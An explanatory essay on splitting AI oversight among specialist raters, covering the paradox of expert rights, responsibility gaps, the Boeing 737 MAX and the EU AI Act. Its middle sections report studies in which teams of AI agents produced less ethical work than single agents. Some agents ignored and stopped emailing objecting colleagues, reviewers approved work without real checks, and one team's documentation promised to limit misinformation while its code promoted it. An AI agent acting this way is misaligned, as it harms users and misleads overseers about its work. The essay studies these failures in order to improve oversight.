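Suppose a developer gives one group of raters decisive authority over whether the dose is correct. Another group has decisive authority over whether a correct dose would make the answer fit for release. The fact raters accept the dose but think the warning is too weak. The safety raters think the warning is strong enough but that the dose is wrong:

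| | Is the dose correct? | Would a correct dose make the answer fit for release? | Is the answer fit for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact raters | Yes (decisive) | No | No |
| Safety raters | No | Yes (decisive) | No |
| System's verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group decides its own question, and the two decisions together imply that the answer is fit for release. The system sends it to the user, although every rater would have withheld it. Dietrich and List call this a paradox of expert rights. In their example, a committee has some experts on carbon emissions and others on the effects of those emissions. The experts' judgments together commit the committee to predicting global warming, although every member rejects that prediction.

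When everyone votes on both parts, a majority vote can't release an answer that every rater opposes. If most raters accept each part, at least one rater accepts both and therefore favours release. With three parts, a majority vote can release such an answer. If the pharmacist faults only the dose, the doctor only the safety and the editor only the tone, each part passes by 2 votes to 1 even though all three oppose release. Specialists with decisive authority would block that answer, because each objection concerns the objector's own field. But they would release an answer everyone opposes if each group objected only to the part in the other group's field.

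That also means the release may be correct. All the raters oppose it, but each group does so because of its opinion on the question it judges less well. Suppose each group acts as a single rater who is right 90% of the time on its own question and 60% of the time on the other's, with independent errors. Suppose also that half of all answers give the correct dose, that half would be fit for release if the dose were correct, and that an answer with a wrong dose is never fit. The fact raters' "yes" multiplies the odds that the dose is correct by 9, and the safety raters' "no" divides them by 1.5, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%. The same calculation gives 86% for the other question, so the probability that the answer is fit for release is 0.857 × 0.857, or about 73%.

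The result changes as the raters get better at judging each other's questions:

| Accuracy on the other group's question | Releases that every rater opposes, per 1,000 answers | Share of these that are fit for release |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 | 73% |
| 70% | 29 | 63% |
| 80% | 17 | 48% |
| 90% | 8 | 25% |

Above about 79% accuracy, the developer would make fewer mistakes by withholding these answers. The harm from each mistake matters too. If releasing a bad answer is three times as harmful as withholding a good one, an overseer should release only answers with more than a 75% chance of being fit. Overall, 81% of the answers that specialists release are fit, but the share is below 75% in every contested group in the table.

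These figures illustrate a general point that Dietrich and List make. When the questions have correct answers, the choice between respecting experts and unanimity depends on which is more accurate. Their accuracy depends on how competent the experts and the other raters are, and on whether their errors are independent.

### Why the conflict is hard to avoid

Dietrich and List prove that no rule for combining judgments can guarantee consistent verdicts while meeting all of these conditions:

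- Raters may hold any complete and consistent set of opinions.
- At least two raters each have decisive authority over at least one question.
- If every rater accepts a claim, the group accepts it.
- The questions are connected.

Two questions are connected if some further set of claims is compatible with an answer to one and with an answer to the other, but not with both answers together. For example, "the dose is correct" and "the answer is not fit for release" are compatible with each other. Each is also compatible with "a correct dose would make the answer fit for release", but all three cannot be true together. The theorem requires every pair of questions on the group's list to be connected in this way.

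The proof generalises the dose example:

1. Suppose rater 1 decides question p and rater 2 decides question q. Because the questions are connected, there is an answer to each, together with a set of further claims Y, such that Y is compatible with either answer but not with both.
2. Let rater 1 hold the answer to p together with Y, and rater 2 the answer to q together with Y. Everyone else holds Y and one of the two answers. All of them have consistent opinions, so the rule must accept this combination.
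3. Rater 1's authority makes the group accept the answer to p, and rater 2's authority makes it accept the answer to q. Everyone accepts Y, so the group must accept Y as well.
4. The group has now accepted claims that cannot all be true.

If even one pair of questions is unconnected, some rule satisfies the other three conditions. Rater 1 decides one question of the pair, rater 2 decides the other, and the group accepts anything else only if every rater does.

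Weakening the specialists' authority doesn't help much. The theorem still holds when a group of specialists can decide a question only if they all agree. It also holds when specialists can only veto particular answers to their question, as long as the whole group must settle every question.

It also applies when people have authority over a question because it affects them. Dietrich and List built their theorem on the liberal paradox, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. In their version, two people called Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants both of them to read it. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd reads it, Prude wants to read it too, to know what is in it. So they agree that Prude should read the book if Lewd does. But if each decides about their own reading, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, which contradicts the one thing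 they agree on.

A developer who let users decide how much risk to take and gave doctors authority over the medical facts could face the same conflict. Accuracy wouldn't settle it, because there may be no correct answer to how much risk someone should prefer. For rights of this kind, Dietrich and List say, the choice depends on how much weight a group gives individual liberty compared with democratic principles.

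### Ways out and what they cost

A single rater who defers to the specialists is enough to remove the contradiction. Suppose an editor joins the two groups and accepts the fact raters' verdict on the dose and the safety raters' verdict on the other question. The editor must then think the answer is fit for release, so opposition is no longer unanimous. The group can adopt all of the editor's opinions, which are consistent, match each specialist group's verdict in its own field, and include everything that all the raters accept. But the answer still goes out against the wishes of both specialist groups, and the editor, the only person who agrees with the release, has contributed no independent judgment.

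A rater who abstains outside their field has a similar effect. An editor with no opinion about the dose or the warning has no basis for opposing release, so even one such rater prevents unanimous opposition. If all the raters abstain outside their fields, nobody opposes release. The fact raters report that the dose is correct, the safety raters report that a correct dose would make the answer fit for release, and the developer never learns that both groups had doubts. Abstaining saves work, but it also discards the opinions of outsiders, who may be right 70% or 80% of the time.

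Developers could instead let a unanimous opinion override the specialists. The number of good answers this would block depends on the outsiders' accuracy. In the example with 60% accuracy, withholding the 44 contested answers would stop about 12 bad releases but block about 32 good answers. At 80% accuracy, it would stop about 9 bad releases and block about 8 good answers. A developer could also send contested answers to another reviewer instead of blocking them. In either case, every rater must give an overall verdict as well as a verdict on one part, so dividing the work saves less effort.

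Dietrich and List mention a suggestion by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees that different rights could have different thresholds for being overridden. For example, a developer might let unanimous opposition override the editor's verdict on tone but not the doctor's verdict that an answer is dangerous.

The remaining option is to give up unanimity and accept that the system will sometimes release answers that everyone opposes. Sen favoured this approach for conflicts over personal rights, where people may agree on something for reasons that disregard other people's rights. To justify it for factual questions, a developer would need evidence that specialists are much better than outsiders on each part. Even then, the developer could find it hard to explain to an injured user why it released an answer that the specialists themselves thought unfit.

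### Probabilities and arguments

Herzberg (2017) proves in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* that the paradox also occurs when raters give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, even though a group can compromise between probabilities. Herzberg published a corrigendum to the paper in 2021.

The dose example shows how this can happen. The raters who judge facts give the dose a 90% chance of being correct, and a 20% chance that a correct dose would make the answer fit for release. The safety raters give 20% and 90% for the same two questions. If the questions are independent and a wrong dose makes an answer unfit, both groups give the answer an 18% chance of being fit (0.9 × 0.2). But using each group's figure only for its own question gives 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Herzberg discusses avoiding the conflict by excluding combinations of opinions that could bring rights into conflict,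 or by avoiding sets of questions in which every pair is connected.

Raters may also have authority over which arguments defeat others. This matters if AI judges debate an answer before anyone decides on it. Li (2018), in *A paradox of expert rights in abstract argumentation*, studies groups that accept an argument if they reject every argument that attacks it, and otherwise reject it. Li proves that a strong form of unanimity can conflict with giving two or more people expert rights over whether one argument attacks another.

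An earlier version of the work, Li's *A Liberal Impossibility of Abstract Argumentation*, has an example about moving polluting industries to poor countries. It involves three arguments:

- A: poor countries agree only because they don't know the dangers.
- B: poor countries agree in return for compensation, so both sides gain.
- C: poor countries know the dangers, but the agreement is unfair.

Brenda thinks A defeats B, and Alan thinks C defeats A. Both think B defeats C. If Brenda has authority over the first pair and Alan over the second, the group must conclude that A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A. Accepting A means rejecting B, which means accepting C, which means rejecting A. Rejecting A leads by the same steps to accepting it.

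Here the group can't reach any verdict, rather than reaching one that everyone opposes. Li rules out leaving an argument undecided because courts, for example, cannot do so. But someone overseeing an AI system usually can, by withholding the answer or asking another person to decide. Li leaves open whether the result follows from Dietrich and List's theorem.

### Which parts of AI oversight are connected

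Dietrich and List's other way out is to give people authority only over unconnected questions. They compare this to people living on separate desert islands, whose decisions don't affect one another. In AI oversight, some parts are directly connected and others only through the overall verdict:

| Parts | Connection | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and safety | A wrong dose can make an answer unsafe | Ask whether the answer would be safe if the dose were correct |
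| Safety and tone | A soothing tone can weaken a warning | Let the doctor judge how the warning reads, and the editor judge the rest |
| Safety and completeness | A missing warning can count against both | Assign missing warnings to one heading |
| Dose and tone | Both affect the overall verdict | Judge them separately, without asking for an overall verdict |

The last row shows why unconnected questions are rare. Whether a dose is acceptable has no logical bearing on whether a sentence sounds kind, but almost any rule that uses both verdicts to reach an overall decision will connect them. Suppose an answer may go out only if its dose, safety and tone all pass, and everyone agrees that it is safe but shouldn't go out. Then the dose and the tone can't both be acceptable, so if one passes, the other must fail.

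A developer can remove this connection by never asking raters whether the whole answer should be released. The specialists then have no unanimous verdict on release to contradict. But this hides the disagreement, just as telling raters to abstain does, so it is a poor choice if outsiders are fairly good judges or if the sub-questions might leave something out.

Dividing the work by subject makes the parts more separate. A doctor's verdict on an ibuprofen answer has no bearing on a programmer's verdict on some code, so each can have authority over their own items. But the two verdicts are connected when the company decides whether to release the model that produced both answers. A limit on average harm, as in Safe RLHF, also connects separate answers, because a very harmful one leaves less room for harm in the others.

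### Should specialists see each other's verdicts?

The order of decisions can change the result. If the majority in the three-rater example first agrees that the dose is correct and then that a correct dose makes the answer fit to release, it has to release the answer. If it first votes against release and then agrees that the dose is correct, it has to conclude that a correct dose is not enough. The raters have the same opinions in both cases, so whoever chooses the order can choose the outcome.

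It makes sense to settle facts before the judgments that depend on them. A doctor who wrongly thinks the limit is 800 milligrams may call the ibuprofen answer unsafe for that reason alone. The dose then counts twice, correctly in the pharmacist's verdict and wrongly in the doctor's. Telling the doctor which dose the pharmacist has confirmed would prevent this. So would asking the doctor to assume the dose is correct, which would also let the two work at the same time.

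But a doctor who sees the pharmacist's verdict is less likely to catch the pharmacist's mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist misses 10% of wrong doses, and a doctor who hasn't seen the verdict would notice 60% of those. If either can ask for a second look at the dose, only 4% of wrong doses escape notice. If the doctor always accepts the pharmacist's verdict, 10% do. However, working separately also leads to many unnecessary second looks, because a doctor who is right about doses 60% of the time would question 40% of the correct ones.

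Seeing other verdicts can also create a halo effect between raters. An editor who learns that the pharmacist rejected the dose may start to find the tone careless. The editor doesn't need the pharmacist's verdict, so there is little reason to share it. Raters who see an AI's verdict may copy it even when it is wrong, as people did in the DeepMind study.

List suggests, citing some evidence, that discussion can bring a group's opinions closer to the orderly pattern in which majority verdicts are consistent. But raters who have talked to one another no longer make independent errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

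A reasonable procedure would have each specialist first record a verdict alone, along with any serious doubts about other parts. The doctor would then learn which dose the pharmacist had confirmed and could revise the safety verdict. The developer would keep both versions, using the first to measure how competent each rater is without help and the revisions to measure how much raters influence one another. Where possible, the doctor should see the pharmacist's source for the dose, not just a tick, because evidence without a verdict helped raters in the DeepMind study.

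## Who is responsible for problems that belong to no part?

A record of each specialist's doubts is useful only if someone has to act on it. Suppose the pharmacist notices that the ibuprofen answer repeats a detail from another user's conversation. The pharmacist approves the dose and mentions the leak in the comments, the doctor approves the safety, and the editor approves the tone. If the combining rule uses only these three verdicts, the answer goes out with the private detail still in it.

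### Three ways to miss a problem

In the simplest case, the developer never asked anyone about the problem and nobody looked for it. The leak would have been such a case if the pharmacist had not happened to see it.

In other cases, several raters see the problem but each expects someone else to deal with it. Suppose the answer has no warning about blood thinners. The pharmacist leaves this to the doctor because it is a matter of safety, and the doctor leaves it to the pharmacist because pharmacists usually check how drugs interact. The problem then gets through as easily as one that belongs to no part, even though it belongs to two.

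Sometimes people discover a failure only after it has caused harm. Suppose a user bleeds badly after following the original answer. The pharmacist had correctly confirmed the general limit, and the editor was right that the tone was kind. The doctor had applied a company standard that counts one mild line as a warning, and the manager who wrote that standard never saw the answer. Everyone did their job, so the company struggles to say who is responsible.

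Any of these failures can occur without the others. If a manager forgot to include privacy in the instructions, nobody looked for the leak, but it is clear who made the mistake. Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* separates causal, moral and prospective responsibility. Nobody had prospective responsibility for the leak, meaning a duty to deal with it in advance. Several people are causally responsible for the bleeding, but it is hard to say that any of them is morally responsible and deserves blame.

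### Many hands and bystanders

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty of assigning blame "the problem of many hands". He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to each decision in different ways. *Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible".

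The philosopher Philip Pettit later described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The paradox of expert rights can produce such a case, because the group's rules may release an answer that every rater opposes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that Thompson and Pettit reach these conclusions too quickly. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and could have acted in a way that made their contribution less likely. The pharmacist could have prevented the release by marking a correct dose as wrong. Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting reasonable for committee members, but it is a poor option for raters because their false verdicts would spoil the data that developers use to measure competence and train reward models. A developer that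 wants to hold raters responsible for the whole answer should give them an honest way to object to it.

Diffusion of responsibility is a different problem because it affects what people do at the time. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom and heard one member of the group apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

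The other voices were recordings, so only one real person could help each time. But if five real listeners had each independently had a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acted would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as for one person who feels solely responsible. A developer who counts on four extra raters to notice whatever the first one misses may therefore gain very little.

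Raters also have a reason not to act that Darley and Latané's students lacked, because each rater has an assigned job and staying within it usually looks like good conduct.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents that share a job can fail in similar ways. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents that ran on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose aims invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted more profit from poor borrowers. The other two involved writing software.

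Teams that ran on Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better than single agents did, but their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored high, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed refusals. People who didn't know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

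Shen and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. Manager agents split each task, and any constraint they left out of a subtask tended to disappear. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did not. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In the software teams, reviewers mostly ran existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

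One team of agents had to build a system that recommended popular news articles while limiting misinformation. One agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, but another agent's code ranked articles higher if they had a high misinformation score. Anyone who read both files could have seen the contradiction. Of the team's top 50 articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task.

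The effect varied between models. Teams running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini were little or no worse than single agents, partly because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even alone. With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than Opus 4.1, the gap almost vanished in the consultancy and in a sepsis treatment task, but stayed the same for news recommendations.

### A manager, eight coders and a safety lead

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what causes the gap and how to close it. Several of them had worked on the earlier study. Using five Claude models, they compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager split the task into eight pieces, and the coders could not talk to one another.

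In the main task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 labelled patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, 28 of them sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

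No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Catching 95% of sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it catches at most half of the cases. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the agents' program caught.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams scored 59 points lower than single agents, or roughly 16 more missed cases out of 28. They scored 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The gaps were only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points with Opus 4.1. The improvement that Shen and colleagues saw with Opus 4.5 evidently did not carry over to later models.

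#### What explains the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. An AI model read the record of every run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference these behaviours could account for. They began with the average advantage of a single agent over a team, after allowing for differences between models. They then added the behaviours to the calculation one at a time, so that it compared runs in which agents had behaved alike:

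| Behaviours taken into account | Remaining advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The advantage falls by 20.2 of its original 24.1 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. A team that tested its program, found the harm and tried to fix it did nearly as well as a single agent that did the same.

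That doesn't prove that the missing behaviours caused the gap. The researchers controlled whether an agent worked alone or in a team, but they didn't control whether it tested anything, and a run that was going well for other reasons might also have included more testing. The AI model that read the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its notes, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

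#### What helped and what didn't

Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably. The researchers had coders review one another's work, appointed separate reviewers, or had the manager review everything. They then repeated each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In two other versions, they told every coder to take personal responsibility for overall safety, or told coders to report concerns to the manager. Darley and Latané's experiment suggests why making every coder responsible might not work, since each could still expect one of the other seven to act.

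The more successful remedy was a safety lead. The manager named one coder who had to make sure that the finished program was safe and who could change any file, whoever had written it. The best results came from combining the lead with a document, written by the manager before dividing the task, that set out what safety required of the whole system. These are the average gains over an ordinary team across the five models, including a second task that involved recommending news:

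| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Lead and document | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |

On the sepsis task, the lead and the document seem to have worked in different ways. Testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 76% of the lead's gain but 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious within their own pieces of work. The lead alone was also less reliable than you would expect from the average. It made no difference with Opus 4.1, and with Opus 4.7 it recovered about 23 of the 36 lost points.

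The results for news were weaker. Teams scored 3 points below single agents with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points below with the other models. The three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the average gap, which was not quite statistically significant, and the lead alone barely helped. This may be partly because teams rarely noticed the problem. Someone saw harm in about 7% of ordinary team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

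In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought Opus 4.1 teams above the level of a single agent.

A higher score in these experiments means more caution, not necessarily better judgment. For example, a program that treated every patient would catch every sepsis case but would need four times the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, so their results show that a lead can make a team behave more like a single agent, which is useful only if that agent chooses well.

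These agents also built things instead of rating outputs, and all were Claude models. The sepsis lead could run the program on labelled records and count the cases it missed. A rater judging one ibuprofen answer has no such test, and can usually only report a fault, not fix it. A lead may therefore help a team of raters less than it helped these coders.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Human institutions can also check parts carefully and miss a danger in the whole. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft, asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how the FAA had certified the flight control system. The panel submitted its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, in 2019.

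The MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, so the certification rules required an assessment of only the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The panel found that the FAA had followed this process and that it worked for separate changes. However, the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond, and it did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the aircraft.

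The panel was especially concerned with MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to act at low speed too. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote in his letter that MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether the consequences of that change went unaddressed partly because of poor communication. Reuters reported that the panel found MCAS had not been evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents.

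The safety issues the FAA (2022) lists include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, and its ability to repeat its commands. Whether one faulty sensor is dangerous depends on what the software does with the reading and how quickly the pilots can respond. Someone who checked only the sensor, only the software or only the pilots' instructions could not have answered that question.

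Hart also warns in his letter that an aircraft can comply with every applicable regulation and still be unsafe, because regulations can't cover every way in which complex systems interact. Similarly, an AI answer can pass every item on a rubric and still be unsafe.

The FAA had authority over the whole aircraft, since it issued the certificate. But AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that the panel found the agency had only "limited involvement" in overseeing MCAS and was not sufficiently aware of what the system did. The panel also reported "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority over the decision but too little knowledge to exercise real authority. A safety lead who receives only a tick from each of three specialists would be in the same position.

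The panel's members recommended that regulators examine how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew. For an AI system, that would mean looking for patterns across answers as well as judging each one. Suppose the system softens its warnings whenever a user sounds anxious. The doctor who reads each answer might find it just about acceptable, and only someone who compared hundreds would notice the pattern.

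The panel did not investigate the causes of the crashes, and its recommendations are a collection of members' views, not a consensus. In its published plan, the FAA later promised a senior manager, supported by subject experts, who would be accountable for carrying out its reforms. That manager oversees the reforms and does not certify aircraft, but the arrangement is similar to a safety lead with specialist advisers.

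### Who could have prevented it?

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) try to work out which decision procedures leave exactly one person responsible. They count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. Diffusion means that two or more people are responsible for the same outcome, and a responsibility gap means that nobody is.

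*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates a responsibility gap with clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither alone could have prevented the execution, so neither is responsible in this sense. Letting the board decide first doesn't help, because the board could not have forced the governor to agree, and the governor could do nothing once the board had refused.

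Specialists with vetoes are in the same position as the board and the governor. These are the people who could have guaranteed a different result under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | A faulty answer goes out | A sound answer stays blocked after two specialists reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Every specialist has a veto | Each specialist | Nobody |
| Specialists vote at the same time, and the majority decides | Nobody | Nobody |
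| Specialists have vetoes, and a lead can also block | Each specialist and the lead | Nobody |
| Specialists advise, and a lead decides | The lead | The lead |

Naumov and Tao prove that the last row reflects a general rule. In their setting, people act one after another and know what the others have done. Any such procedure that never spreads responsibility over several people must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some point one person can choose any outcome. With only two people, one of them must have that power from the start.

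However, giving one person full power doesn't ensure that only that person is responsible. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model of the US Constitution, Congress can pass any bill by overriding the president's veto. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress then lets it die, both are responsible because either could have made it law. Similarly, if a lead can overrule the doctor but the doctor's approval is enough for release when the lead does nothing, both may be responsible for a bad release.

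Braham and van Hees prove a related result with their own definition of responsibility. Unless one person can force any outcome, a procedure must allow either some features of an outcome for which nobody is responsible, or different people to be responsible for different features of the same outcome. They call the latter fragmentation and think it is usually the better choice. Dividing oversight among specialists fragments responsibility on purpose, so that the pharmacist answers for the dose and the doctor for the safety verdict. Braham and van Hees object that fragmentation makes blame harder to assign, because someone has to decide how much each feature mattered. After a serious injury, the pharmacist and the doctor would have good reason to dispute that decision.

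These theorems are about who deserves blame, not how people behave. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that Naumov and Tao's result therefore does not predict theirs, although both results support giving one agent authority over the outcome. Several people can share responsibility in the formal sense and all act promptly, while a lead who is solely responsible in that sense can fail to look for problems.

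### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them.

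These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates.

The Act is right to require both competence and authority, because an overseer must be able to recognise a dangerous answer and stop it. But Article 26 does not require any one overseer to be responsible for the whole. A hospital could assign one competent person to accuracy and another to patient safety, and still have nobody watching for leaks of private data.

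The Act deliberately spreads authority for one use, remote biometric identification, which might compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If both confirm a wrong match, either could have prevented what follows. The second check makes responsibility more diffuse, but that is worth accepting when a false match could lead to an arrest.

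The Act's reach is also limited. These duties apply to people who oversee a system in use, not to raters whose judgments train it. A general chatbot that answers a question about ibuprofen also would not normally count as high-risk.

### Does a lead bring back the single judge?

A lead who can release an answer over the doctor's objection is a single judge with advisers, but one who can only block answers or send them back is a fourth specialist, who covers whatever the others weren't asked about. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead was closer to a single judge, because it could rewrite anyone's work.

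But their experiment doesn't show whether a generalist can overrule specialists well. The lead had a different assignment and more power than the coders it corrected, but it ran on the same model, so it was no less skilled. An overseer of the ibuprofen answer would often have to correct people who know more than the overseer does.

Suppose the pharmacist is right about doses 90% of the time and the lead 70%, with independent errors. Over 1,000 answers, they will disagree on about 340 doses, and a lead who always overruled the pharmacist would correct about 70 mistakes and introduce about 270. If correct and incorrect doses are equally common, the lead should overrule the pharmacist only when the lead's own evidence makes the lead more than 90% sure about that particular dose, for example after finding the limit in a reference work.

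The lead is more useful where no specialist has a better claim to decide. This includes faults that nobody was assigned to find, like the leak, and conflicts between parts, as in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's inter-domain queries. No specialist is an expert on those queries, and neither is the lead. The case for letting the lead decide is that someone must, and the organisation can then ask that person for reasons.

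A reasonable division would let specialists settle the facts in their fields and require the lead's approval to release any answer. Nobody could then release an answer that the doctor had found dangerous, so the organisation would sometimes block good answers, and no one person would be solely to blame.

Appointing a lead could also make the specialists less watchful. Suppose each of three specialists has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting a leak, independently of the others. At least one will report it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Adding a lead who notices 60% of leaks raises this to 86% if the specialists keep reporting. But if they stop because everything outside their own part is now the lead's job, the figure falls to 60%, lower than with no lead. Shen and colleagues suspect that reviewers had this effect on their AI teams, since each agent could assume that safety was someone else's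 job.

To prevent this, the developer could ask every specialist whether anything else is wrong with the answer, and require a yes or no. The lead would have to record a decision on every yes. Specialists would then be responsible for reporting problems and the lead for handling them, so neither the pharmacist nor the doctor could leave a missing warning to the other. If a reported problem later harmed someone, the record would show who had decided to ignore it.

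An AI model could serve as the lead and read every answer. It would help less if it shared the specialists' blind spots, as a copy of the same model probably would. It also couldn't be held responsible for a mistake the way a person can. Jiang and Naumov suggest that legal and moral responsibility for what AI agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. So a company that appoints an AI lead would still need to name a person who is responsible for the lead's decisions.

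That person could not read every answer. At two minutes each, they would get through 240 in an eight-hour day. If one answer in 1,000 leaks private data, a random sample of 240 has a 21% chance of including a leak. After ten working days the chance is 91%, but by then users will have received many other leaks. So a human lead who reads samples is much more likely to discover a recurring fault than to stop each faulty answer. To act on a discovery, the lead needs the power to change the specialists' instructions or withdraw the system.
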